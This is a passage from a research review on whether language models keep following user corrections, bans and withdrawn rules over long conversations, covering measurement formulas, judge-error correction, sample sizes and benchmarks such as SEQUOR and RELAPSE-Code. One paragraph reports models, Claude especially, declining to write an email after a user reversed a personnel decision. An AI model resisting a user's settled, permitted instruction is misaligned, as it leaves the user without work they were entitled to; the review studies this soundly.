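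A real decline in compliance can also stop because lapsed models start complying again. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on each turn a compliant model has a 2% chance of lapsing and a lapsed one has a 10% chance of returning to compliance. After 100 turns, only 13% of conversations have never had a lapse, but 83% are following the correction, and that share has stopped falling.

Varshney and Yadav report both kinds of figure for Llama-3.1-8B, in conversations of four to eight turns where users added, changed and withdrew rules. The model satisfied 79% of the rules in force, but only 27.5% of conversations had no failures, counting any return to a withdrawn rule as a failure. Zhu reports prevalence rather than first lapse because a model can return to compliance. Gamage's main figures also measure prevalence, since they come from a final request in separate conversations of different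 lengths.

Which figure matters depends on how much harm a single failure does. A user who corrects the use of bullet points will mostly care about prevalence. If the user asked the model never to mention a client's name in a draft, the first lapse may be the only one that matters.

### The depth at which compliance crosses 50%

A tester who checks only a few depths can estimate by interpolation where compliance falls to one half. Gamage draws a straight line between the last tested depth above 50% and the first one below it. If these depths are a and b, with compliance rates C(a) and C(b), the crossing point is:

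d = a + (b − a) × (C(a) − 0.50) / (C(a) − C(b))

In an invented test, 19 of 30 conversations comply at turn 10 (63.3%) and 13 of 30 at turn 20 (43.3%). Linear interpolation estimates that compliance reaches 50% at 10 + 10 × 0.133/0.200, or 16.7 turns. With only 30 conversations, this estimate is far too imprecise to justify the decimal place, since the 95% interval for the rate at turn 10 alone runs from 46% to 78%. One of Gamage's estimates, 10.6 turns, has an interval from 5.0 to 16.7. If compliance never falls below 50% and the last turn tested is 25, the correct result to report is "more than 25 turns".

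The crossing point, where compliance falls to 50%, can differ from the depth at which the correction has lost half its effect. If the model complies 40% of the time without a correction, a correction that starts at 100% has lost half its effect when compliance reaches 70%. If the model complies 60% of the time without one, compliance could settle at 60%, where the correction has no effect left, and never reach the crossing point. The crossing point also depends on the starting level, because a model that starts at 55% needs only a slight decline to reach it.

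### Errors in the scoring

All these figures depend on scoring the answers correctly. A program can score simple constraints. Gamage's checker, for example, looks for the characters that begin a bullet point. Such checkers are consistent, but they can misjudge answers they can't parse. Zhu compared checkers for coding rules with human raters on 762 answers and found complete agreement on the 713 that the checkers could parse. Every disagreement was among the other 49, which the checkers counted as failures even when the code looked right.

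A correction such as "be less formal" usually needs a judge model, which makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of compliant answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of lapses it catches. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from epidemiology:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

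If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and 60 of 100 answers actually comply, the judge will pass 54 of those 60 and 12 of the 40 lapses, for a judged rate of 66%. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60.

Judge errors make declines look smaller. With this judge, a true fall from 90% to 50% would appear as a fall from 84% to 60%, which is 24 points instead of 40. The measured decline is the true decline multiplied by the denominator of the formula, here 0.60.

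The correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and they may not. Suppose the judge's specificity falls from 0.70 early in the conversation to 0.50 later, perhaps because the later answers are longer. A true fall from 80% to 70% would then produce a judged rate of 78% at both depths, hiding the decline. Correcting both figures with the early error rates would give 80% at both depths. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a comparable problem between models. On biology questions, one judge's denominator was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's, and using one model's calibration for both could reverse which model seemed better. This is a reason for persistence studies to have people label some answers at every depth.

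Those labels need to include enough lapses, which may be scarce just after a correction. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of specificity was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In the example above, 200 labels divided equally between compliant answers and lapses would still leave an uncertainty of about 8 points either way, however many answers the judge scored. The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt add further uncertainty. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ignoring such sources made standard errors 53% to 70% too small.

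### How many conversations a test needs

Answers from the same conversation are not independent, because an early lapse can affect every answer after it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. In a hypothetical persistence test with 50 conversations of 20 answers each, a correlation of 0.3 between answers in the same conversation would make the 1,000 answers about as informative as 150 independent ones. At a compliance rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 3 percentage points to more than 7.

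The usual solution is to resample whole conversations with replacement, recalculate the result each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several conversations share the same task, the resampling should draw whole tasks, as Zhu does. The same procedure can account for judge error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resampled whole papers 10,000 times, drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time, and applied the correction formula.

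Tools such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculate how many items a test needs to detect a given difference. For a fall from 80% to 70%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting it, the standard approximation is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² ≈ 290

Detecting the ten-point fall would take 290 separate conversations at each depth. Probing the same conversations at both depths can reduce the number needed, because differences between conversations largely cancel out. If 15% of them went from compliance to lapse and 5% went the other way, about 150 would be enough. An imperfect judge increases the number needed. With the judge described above, the ten-point fall would appear as a six-point fall, and the unpaired test would need about 810 conversations at each depth. With 30 per depth, as in Gamage's experiment, the test could reliably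 detect a fall from 80% only if it were about 33 points or more.

### Turns and tokens

Twenty turns can contain 2,000 tokens of small talk or 100,000 tokens of code. A user who pastes in an 8,000-token contract adds as much text in one turn as in twenty ordinary ones.

In Gamage's regression, token count predicted failure but turn count did not (p = 0.78). Gamage therefore recommends converting a crossing depth into a token budget, so that 10.6 turns becomes roughly 15,000 tokens. But the extra tokens came largely from the cloud-tool descriptions, and the neutral ones accounted for only 38% of the added failures in one model and none in the other. Token count may therefore have predicted failure partly because it tracked what the text was about.

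Other experiments also suggest that length is only part of the explanation. In *FronTalk* (2026), a test of building websites through conversation, cutting the limit on how much history Claude 4 Sonnet could see from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 raised one of its scores from 42.0 to 47.8, still far below the 76.1 it reached in a single turn. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) put three turns' worth of requests into one long prompt. Models did worse than on the original short prompt, but much better than when the requests came one at a time. Length still matters, though. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors.

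A persistence result should include the number of turns and tokens between the correction and the probe, the total length of the input, and the number of intervening answers to which the correction applied. Over twenty requests for advice, a model could break a ban on bullet points in every answer, but a rule about how to write emails may never apply.

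## Standing rules over dozens of turns

The kitchen correction lapsed after twenty turns, but most tests of instruction following are much shorter. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) traces how these tests have lengthened. Multi-IF, from 2024, ran for three turns and added a requirement at both the second and third. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 0.877 to 0.707. MMMT-IF, from the same year, asked questions about images for up to twenty turns under as many as six rules, and the average score of three models fell from 0.81 to 0.64. Both tests added rules as the conversation went on, so the drops reflect both the longer conversation and the larger number of rules.

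PrefEval, the benchmark in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, tests one preference at a time, using 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. Most models followed a stated preference less than 10% of the time after ten turns. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to infer that the preference applied to the question. Newer models do much better with explicit rules that apply to every answer, though they still follow those rules less often as the conversation continues.

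### How SEQUOR chose its rules

The best evidence on explicit rules comes from SEQUOR, the fifty-turn benchmark. Canaverde and colleagues took its rules from real chats. A language model read the English conversations in a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and extracted demands about the form or style of an answer, such as a 100-word limit or a snarky tone. Three judge models then tried each rule on 100 tasks, and a rule stayed in the pool only if it passed three filters:

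- It made sense for at least 70% of the tasks.
- Answers written without the rule broke it at least 70% of the time.
- The judges agreed on whether an answer followed it at least 70% of the time.

This left 1,446 rules. The second filter supplies part of the baseline that *RefuteBench* lacked, because a model would seldom follow the remaining rules by accident. But the researchers checked this only on four small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

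Each of 200 simulated people asks 50 everyday questions from a fixed script and never comments on the answers. Each script runs under seven conditions, for 1,400 conversations in total. In two conditions, the user sets either one rule or three at the start. In two more, the user replaces a single rule every five or every ten turns. In another two, the user adds rules every five or every ten turns until there are three. The seventh condition mixes additions and replacements at random. The study tested ten models with downloadable weights and one without, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which did best overall.

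### Fifty turns under the same rule

An answer succeeds only if it follows every rule in force. The table gives the fall in the success rate between the first turn and the fiftieth, apparently in percentage points:

| Rules in force | Average fall, all models | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One from the start | 26 | 11–12 |
| Three from the start | 38 | 25 |
| One at first, growing to three | 63 | 40 |
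| Random additions and replacements | 27 | 9 |

The paper's abstract reports a drop "exceeding 11%" for a single rule, and Kutomanov repeats that figure. It is the best model's result, and the average model's drop was more than twice as large.

The 63-point fall overstates the effect of time, because it compares a first turn with one rule to a last turn with three. A model that always followed each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others, would drop from 90% to 73% even with no forgetting. But adding rules gradually does seem to lower scores. After the third rule arrived, models scored lower than they did at the same point in conversations that had started with all three. This matters for ordinary users, who tend to add corrections as they go. The kitchen user might ask for prose at turn 4, metric units at turn 9 and shorter answers at turn 15.

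The judge model, GPT-oss-120B, was fairly accurate. Canaverde and colleagues tested it on answers that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had written either to follow a rule or to break it. It correctly classified 88.3% of the compliant answers and 98.8% of the violations, or 93.55% overall. Under the correction formula for judge errors, a measured fall of 26 points implies a true fall of about 30, if the judge was as accurate at turn 50 as on these single-turn answers. An answer that followed three rules would pass all three checks only 69% of the time if the judge's errors were independent, so those errors explain some of the low scores for three rules. GPT-oss-120B was also one of the eleven models tested, so it graded its own answers.

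Lost text may also explain part of the decline. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software dropped the oldest messages, which could include the only statement of the rule. The random condition helps check this because no rule in force there was more than fifteen turns old. The average fall was still 27 points, although the number of rules also varied.

*AFVE-Bench* (2026) identifies a gap in the scoring of several benchmarks of this kind, including EvolIF, the test of changing instructions introduced in *One Battle After Another*. These benchmarks don't penalize a model that satisfies the current request but keeps describing the earlier one. For example, an assistant could begin every answer with "Here it is without bullet points" and still get a perfect score.

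### When a new rule replaces an old one

The replacement condition is the closest to a correction, since the user changes the rule partway through and the model has to stop following the old one. In the ten-turn version, the user gives a new rule at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41, and average accuracy recovers each time. Even at turn 41, models follow the new rule about as well as they followed the first one.

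A long conversation doesn't by itself prevent a model from adopting a correction, though the model often stops following the new rule sooner than it stopped following the opening one.

SEQUOR can't show why the later declines are steeper. The old rules and the answers that followed them are still in the transcript, and those answers may serve as examples of the wrong behaviour. The new rule also lacks the advantage of being in the opening message. A condition in which the user gives the first and only rule at turn 11 would help separate these explanations, but the benchmark doesn't have one. When SEQUOR tests rule changes, it also replaces every rule within ten turns, so those tests can't show whether a correction would last for twenty.

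Other experiments make interference from the old text more plausible. *Lost with a Map* (2026) changed a value partway through a conversation, then hid the original mention of either the old value or the new one to see how much a model's answer depended on each. Right after the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention.

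*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) found a similar pull within a few sentences. Its items resemble "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the overridden statement multiplied the odds of the old value over the new one by about 1.8 to 10, compared with a control in which Thursday was the day of a dinner. The models didn't necessarily answer "Thursday", but the correction had not cancelled the earlier sentence's effect. In six of the models, the old value influenced the answer through later text, including the correction itself.

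Mentioning an old preference can lead a model to use it again, even when the user says it is out of date. In *When Context Changes* (2026), a user switches from visual learning to reading and later remarks that "visual" was an earlier choice that is no longer current. Moving that remark closer to the final question raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of answering with the old preference from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old preference in either position. These three experiments all concern stated facts and preferences, so the results may not hold for a habit such as writing in lists.

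### Does the decline level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, are more optimistic. They studied drift, the movement of a model's behaviour away from its instructions as a conversation grows, and argue that it settles at a stable level. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model and GPT-4.1. Both models receive the same conversation, and the divergence is zero if they assign the same probability to every possible next token. Dongre and colleagues describe how it changes from turn to turn as:

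D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − effect of any reminder

Here g is the systematic push on the divergence. If g becomes negative when the divergence is large, the model gets pulled back, and D hovers around an equilibrium D*, the level at which the expected change is zero. Apart from noise, the remaining distance to D* shrinks by a constant factor λ, between 0 and 1, at each turn. To estimate the equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

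D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t), which gives D* = −a/b

For LLaMA-3.1-8B the estimate was 20.4, or 17.6 when the experimenters restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

The evidence for an equilibrium is thin. It comes from three open models in conversations of about eight to ten turns. A negative slope b is meant to show the restoring pull, but noise can also produce one, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The comparison with GPT-4.1 also cannot detect any lapse that both models share. In one of the two tasks, the user first demands a formal text with exactly three bullet points and then asks for something more conversational with personal anecdotes, so a model that complies with the later request is arguably following instructions.

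SEQUOR's longer conversations allow a rough test. If λ were 0.8 (an illustrative value), 89% of the eventual decline would happen in the first ten turns, and the curve would then be almost flat. But Canaverde and colleagues describe a consistent decrease for a single rule over the fifty turns. A λ of 0.97 would fit that better, with 78% of the decline complete after fifty turns. Only 22% would be complete after eight, so an eight-turn experiment would hardly be long enough to show the equilibrium. The two studies used different models and measures, and an average over many rules can keep falling after some individual curves have flattened. Even so, the early plateau in *Drift No More?* is not a reliable basis for predicting what happens by turn 50.

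The replacement condition is harder to reconcile with the equation. If each new rule reset the divergence to its starting value, and g and the noise stayed the same, the decline after every reset would follow the same curve. SEQUOR's later declines were often steeper, so the pull away from a rule seems to strengthen as the conversation gets longer.

Compliance has to level off eventually because it can't go below zero. Users need to know whether it levels off at 90% or 40%, but the divergence from GPT-4.1 can't be converted into a compliance rate.

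### Frontier models and users who change the task

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is a small model. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested larger ones, including GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. They took problems with known answers and invented earlier turns in which the user wanted something slightly different. The user's last request is the original problem, so the original answer key still works.

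The user can reveal a missing detail, revise an earlier one (a restaurant in Brooklyn instead of New York) or switch to a related task that reuses some of the details. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy, in percent, when each kind of change happened twice:

| Changes during the conversation | Maths | Database queries | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single message) | 99 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
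| Details revealed | 96 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details revised | 97 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three kinds | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

The paper emphasises the drop in maths from 99% to 80.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell similarly, from 98% to 82%. But revision is the change most like a correction, and by itself it lowered GPT 5.5's scores by two to four points on three of the tasks. The software repair score rose, but only by two problems out of fifty. Switching tasks lowered scores much more in maths and database queries. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state what the user currently wanted, it was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches.

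Models sometimes did worse over multiple turns than with a single message, even when they were given the current request. On database queries with task switches, restating the full request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, but it scored 80% with a single message. *When Users Change Their Minds* also found that giving models the correct final requirements helped but did not restore single-message performance. In its calibration test of 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of outdated and withdrawn information in the conversations increased.

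Some of the worst results that Tack and colleagues report have little to do with memory. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero on software repair with all three kinds of change. The paper attributes such failures to agents using up their 100 tool calls per turn, mostly searching files.

These are good results for revisions, but the conversations had at most seven turns, and the answer key covered only the last one. SEQUOR did not test GPT 5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its fifty-turn curves are for weaker models. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger ones.

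Even a strong model may not accept a correction in the first place. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a user discusses a personnel decision with the model and decides not to rehire someone, then reverses the decision and asks for an email to match. GPT wrote the requested email in all 45 runs, Gemini and DeepSeek in 44 each, Kimi in 26 and Claude in only 4. Five of the models also received the instruction with no history and always complied, so earlier conversation can keep a model from following an instruction it would otherwise follow. Kimi complied 53% of the time when the user had been decisive beforehand and 27% when the user had wavered. Questioning a sudden reversal about someone's job may be reasonable, and a request to stop using bullet points would probably meet less resistance.

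### Changes the user states or only implies

A user's wishes can also change without an explicit correction. If the kitchen user mentions that they now use a screen reader, a considerate assistant might drop the bulleted lists or at least ask whether to keep them.

*HORIZONBENCH* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer changed preferences, using 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history of about 4,300 turns. Life events change a user's preferences, but the user never states the new ones. The model then chooses among five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When models answered wrongly about a changed preference, they picked the outdated reply 38% of the time on average, compared with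 the 25% expected if they had chosen evenly among the wrong replies.

The benchmark is less informative about changed preferences than it appears from these numbers. Average accuracy was 28.9% for preferences that had not changed and 26.0% for those that had, so most of the difficulty came from something other than change. The test is unusually hard because the researchers kept only questions that all five models on a screening panel had answered wrongly without the history. Relaxing this filter raised average accuracy by about 12 points. At least two of the screening models were also among the 25 evaluated.

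The answers the paper treats as correct are also debatable. Majority votes among human annotators matched them 56% to 64% of the time. In the paper's main example, a restaurant owner who has announced a run for city council is supposed to want step-by-step plans, but the reply marked correct compares her to the Liberty Bell and gives her a mantra. The more convincing result is that the gap between changed and unchanged preferences grew from 2.9 to 5.7 points when the relevant history was at most two weeks old, so the length of the history can't be the whole explanation.

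A later study of nine models directly compares stated and implied changes in preference. The figures here are second-hand, taken from the available summary, Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), which an AI model wrote. Models were nearly perfect when users said outright that a preference had changed, but got between 2.2% and 13.3% right when an event only implied the change. People got 93.3%, which suggests that these questions had clearer answers than the ones in HorizonBench. Some models worked out what the event meant in their written reasoning but were no more likely to act on it.

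*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models could usually pick a suitable reply from a list but kept relying on old preferences when they wrote their own. The gap between picking and writing exceeded 35% when the preference was uncertain or the user had revised it.

The near-perfect score on stated changes is encouraging for corrections, but it doesn't show how long the models would keep following them. According to Barlark, presenting the test as an ordinary conversation improved accuracy on implied changes by 52 points, but the models also began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. Such a model might take the screen reader into account without being told to, but when the kitchen user mentions being in a hurry, it might also decide that a bulleted list would now be welcome.

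## Corrections that tell a model to stop doing something

The kitchen user's correction forbids a behaviour, and such instructions are common. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) examined 3,387 files in which software developers keep standing instructions for coding agents. Lists of dos and don'ts were the most common type of content and appeared in 81% of files on average across four file formats.

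A prohibition tells a model to leave out something it might otherwise produce, such as bullet points, while a requirement tells it to add something, such as a cost estimate at the end of every answer. A user can also withdraw an earlier request. If the kitchen user asks for cost estimates at turn 2 and cancels them at turn 10, any later estimates probably come from the old request rather than the model's default behavior.

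Requirements, prohibitions and withdrawals may fail in different ways because they leave different evidence in the transcript. Each time a model follows a requirement, its answer adds an example of the required behaviour. An answer that follows a prohibition only leaves out the prohibited behaviour. After a user withdraws a request, the transcript still contains the request and the answers that followed it, along with the message cancelling it.

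### Three required phrases and five bans

Gamage tested requirements and prohibitions together in the scripted software investigation. At turn 2, the user tells the model to read a policy file with eight rules. Every answer must begin with "STATUS:", include an incident number and end with an audit tag. No answer may contain bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person or the word "however". At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checks it against all eight rules.

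The study included 4,416 trials on 12 models, usually 30 for each combination of model, length and condition. One condition used only the three tools needed for the investigation, and another added the twenty cloud-tool descriptions. A third replaced those descriptions with neutral ones and covered only two models.

Without the added tools, Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. The incident number was in every summary at every length, so a user who checked only for the number would have thought the model was still following the rules.

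Rule-by-rule results are available for four models. The table shows compliance at turn 5 and turn 25 for three of them, in percent, without the added tools:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 to 100 | 57 to 100 | 100 to 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 to 100 | 37 to 100 | 100 to 100 |
| End with the audit tag | 100 to 100 | 43 to 87 | 47 to 33 |
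| No "however" | 100 to 100 | 100 to 97 | 100 to 100 |
| No headers | 100 to 87 | 100 to 100 | 100 to 100 |
| No first person | 100 to 97 | 100 to 97 | 100 to 93 |
| No code blocks | 100 to 53 | 100 to 100 | 100 to 93 |
| No bullet points | 73 to 20 | 77 to 63 | 60 to 10 |

The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, broke no rules in 178 conversations without the added tools and used bullet points in 2 of 185 conversations with the tools. Gamage does not know why it did so much better.

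The table supports a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Compliance fell sharply only for the bullet-point ban and, for Mistral, the code-block ban. Mistral's average compliance across its five bans fell from 95% at turn 5 to 80% at turn 16, a much smaller drop than for bullet points alone. Models also didn't always follow requirements more reliably than bans. At turn 5, Nemotron failed each of the three requirements more often than any of the bans, and Qwen left out the audit tag more often than it used bullet points.

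Gamage's most striking p-value, below 10⁻³³ for Mistral, comes from a test of whether the model broke bans more often than requirements overall. A separate test of whether that gap grew with conversation length gave p = 0.040. The evidence for a growing gap was stronger in Nemotron, but that model also included required phrases more reliably in longer conversations, which widens the gap even if the model breaks bans no more often.

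Compliance with the bullet-point ban fell below 50% after an estimated 10.6 turns for Mistral and 7.1 for Qwen (95% interval 5.0 to 10.5). The paper attributes both estimates to the conversations with cloud tools. But Qwen's compliance in those conversations was already down to 10% at turn 5, so the 7.1 estimate doesn't fit them. It matches the results without those tools.

Without the added tools, Qwen's compliance was also 10% at turn 25. By this measure, about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions lowered compliance by turn 5 as much as twenty more turns of conversation did. This fits the regression in which token count predicted failure and turn count did not. The comparison doesn't show whether the amount of text or its content was responsible, because neither of the models tested with neutral descriptions is among the four with rule-by-rule results.

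For the other eight models, the paper reports only the share of trials in which they broke at least one rule. Without the added tools, that share rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, and fell from 10% to 3% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial at every length, so the measure couldn't detect any decline in its compliance.

All eight rules concern formatting or wording, so the results may not apply to other kinds of rules, such as a ban on revealing a client's name. The rules also came from a file near the start, not in response to a mistake by the model, so they are more like opening rules than corrections.

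### The habit behind the ban

A model asked for a detailed incident summary will often use bullet points, but it can easily leave out the word "however" even when no rule forbids it. Gamage ran no conversations without the rules, so we can't tell from the study how often models would have complied by chance. For a ban on a single word, they may do so nearly every time. Varshney and Yadav found that answers Llama-3.1-8B wrote without any rules satisfied their forbidden-word rules about 95% of the time. Near-perfect compliance with the "however" ban may therefore be very weak evidence of persistence.

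Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the effect of a model's existing tendency directly. The experiment used 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France. Rana first calculated the probability that Qwen2.5-7B would give that word, then forbade the word and sampled 16 answers. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when the original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. The fitted curve is:

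chance of breaking the ban = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

P₀ is the probability of the word without the ban. The predicted failure rate is 5% when P₀ is close to 0, 17% when it is 0.5 and 45% when it is close to 1.

These bans are more restrictive than the kitchen user's. A model that must name the capital of France in one word without saying "Paris" has no good answer left, while the kitchen assistant can write a good paragraph instead of bullet points. Rana's tests also had only one turn, so they help explain why some bans start with lower compliance than others, but not why compliance with the bullet-point ban falls as a conversation gets longer.

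Forbidding a word also puts it in the prompt, which could make the model more likely to use it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and in 13% of those where it didn't. When the ban failed, it had more often lowered the word's probability, but not by enough.

Bans aren't always hard to follow. *One Battle After Another* found that, among rules a program could check, models best followed those that required them to include or exclude specific content. Rules that required planning at the level of words and characters were the hardest. How much an instruction changes what the model would have written therefore seems to matter more than whether it says "do" or "don't".

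Another possibility is that following a requirement reinforces it. By turn 25, a model that has followed the rules has begun many answers with "STATUS:" and can copy the pattern. Gamage prefers the explanation that attention to the policy weakens as text accumulates, but acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the two. Copying doesn't easily explain why Qwen kept leaving out its audit tag, which is as visible in earlier answers as the status line.

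### Scoring a conversation whose rules change

Gamage's rules stay in force throughout. For conversations where they change, Varshney and Yadav define three kinds of edit. ADD introduces a rule, AMEND replaces it with a new version, and REVOKE withdraws it. After each edit, their software updates a list of active rules and a list of withdrawn ones, which includes the old versions of amended rules. They call an entry in the second list a tombstone. The two scores for each answer are:

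persistence = active rules the answer follows / all active rules

relapse = withdrawn rules the answer still follows / all withdrawn rules that count

A withdrawn rule doesn't count if ordinary answers would often satisfy it anyway, and the old version of a rule doesn't count if the new version implies it. Persistence here is a share of the rules in force at one turn, including rules the model never followed, so it isn't quite the same as P(k).

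Here is an invented version of the kitchen conversation:

| Turn | User's edit | Model's answer | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ADD exactly three bullet points; ADD a limit of 100 words | Three bullets, 80 words | 2/2 | None withdrawn |
| 2 | ADD "Anything else?" at the end | Three bullets, 120 words, closing phrase | 2/3 | None withdrawn |
| 3 | AMEND the limit to 60 words | Three bullets, 55 words, closing phrase | 3/3 | None that count |
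| 4 | REVOKE the bullet points | Three bullets, 70 words, closing phrase | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| 5 | REVOKE the closing phrase | Prose, 50 words, closing phrase | 1/1 | 1/2 |

At turn 3, the old 100-word limit is added to the withdrawn list, but it isn't counted toward relapse because any answer within 60 words also satisfies it. At turn 4, the model makes both kinds of error, exceeding the new limit and continuing to use bullets. At turn 5, it follows the only active rule but still ends with a phrase the user has cancelled. Average persistence is 83% over the five turns, and average relapse is 75% over the two turns where it can be measured.

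Both scores are needed because a model that ignored every rule would have almost no relapse, and a model that tried to follow every rule it had ever received could have high persistence and high relapse.

Withdrawing a requirement doesn't forbid the behaviour. A user who says the closing phrase is no longer necessary might not mind seeing it occasionally. Excluding rules that answers often satisfy by chance makes this less of a problem, because a model would rarely produce the remaining behaviours unless the old instruction still influenced it.

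Varshney and Yadav tested an untrained Llama-3.1-8B, meaning one without their additional training, in 240 scripted conversations. Its persistence at each turn, in percent, was:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 88.7 | 84.2 | 80.3 | 77.1 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 68.1 | 65.3 |

Relapse, the share of withdrawn rules the model still followed, stayed between 9% and 13% on every turn after an edit, with no trend. By contrast, the model followed fewer of the active rules as the conversation went on.

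The rules active at turn 8 began at different times, so the persistence figures don't trace the decline of a single rule. The conversations also lasted between four and eight turns, so if the lengths were evenly spread, only about 50 of the 240 reached turn 8. Relapse also varied between models, at 13% for Llama and 23% for Qwen2.5-7B on a separate set of 300 conversations that included unfamiliar kinds of rules.

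Users can see more relapses even when the relapse rate for each withdrawn rule stays flat, because the number of withdrawn rules can grow. If each withdrawn rule independently has an 11% chance of affecting an answer, there is a 37% chance that at least one of four will affect it.

Telling Llama in the system prompt to write out the active and withdrawn rules before each answer reduced persistence from 79% to 59% and increased relapse from 11% to 16%. The lists it wrote were correct only 0.3% of the time.

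### Withdrawn functions in code

Zhu's benchmark, RELAPSE-Code, tests how models handle withdrawn requests in programming tasks. It uses 67 problems from HumanEval, a standard set of small Python exercises. In each script, the user states the problem and then asks for several extra functions, whose bodies can be empty. After some unrelated requests, the user cancels one of the functions by name and asks the model to keep the code lean. The model then answers with a single program.

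The extra functions do nothing, so leaving one in doesn't affect whether the program solves the problem. The checker parses the code, looks for a definition of the cancelled function, and confirms that no active rule requires it. A comment that mentions the function's name doesn't count as a relapse.

Reading the code by eye was less reliable than using the checker. A human annotator and the checker initially disagreed about four of 182 sampled programs. In all four, the annotator had missed a function definition that was wrongly marked as removed in an accompanying comment.

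The share of programs from Qwen3-8B that still contained the cancelled function, in percent, was:

| Extra functions requested | Cancelled after unrelated requests | Cancelled at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 23.8 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 40.3 | 30.4 |

The rise from 1.1% to 40.3% is well supported, but it isn't purely an effect of the number of rules. When the user has requested eight functions and cancelled one, the model has to write seven nearly identical functions and skip the eighth. Eight unrelated rules about length, tone and layout might interfere with one another much less.

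Two stronger models, Qwen3-max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in 600 and 594 programs respectively. Zero relapses in 600 programs is strong evidence that the true rate in this test is below about 0.5%. Relapse is therefore mainly a problem for the small model, at least with up to eight requested functions.

Zhu also varied how long the conversation continued after the withdrawal. With Qwen3-8B, relapse was 23.3% when the user requested the program immediately after cancelling the function. Relapse was only 1.7 percentage points lower at the longest delay, eight turns, than at the shortest (95% interval for the change, −7.5 to +3.6). These results don't rule out a small increase over eight turns or a larger one later. In the table above, relapse was higher when unrelated requests came before the withdrawal, so a delay before cancelling a rule may matter even if a delay afterwards does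 not.

These scripts, written in Chinese, differ from an ordinary chat because they contain only the user's messages, and the model replies once at the end. The user therefore cancels the extra function before the model can write it. The test measures whether a cancelled instruction still has an effect, not whether an established behaviour returns. In a real conversation, earlier answers containing the function could make relapse more common.

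### Why the two failures follow different curves

Varshney and Yadav measured both failures in the same conversations, so differences between models or tasks can't explain why models increasingly forgot active rules but obeyed withdrawn ones at a steady rate. Zhu's results agree with the steady rate for withdrawn rules. The active extra functions were also rarely missing, and in a pilot, relapse into withdrawn rules reached between 10% and 65% while failures to follow active rules stayed near zero. Forgetting an active rule and obeying a withdrawn one are therefore separate weaknesses.

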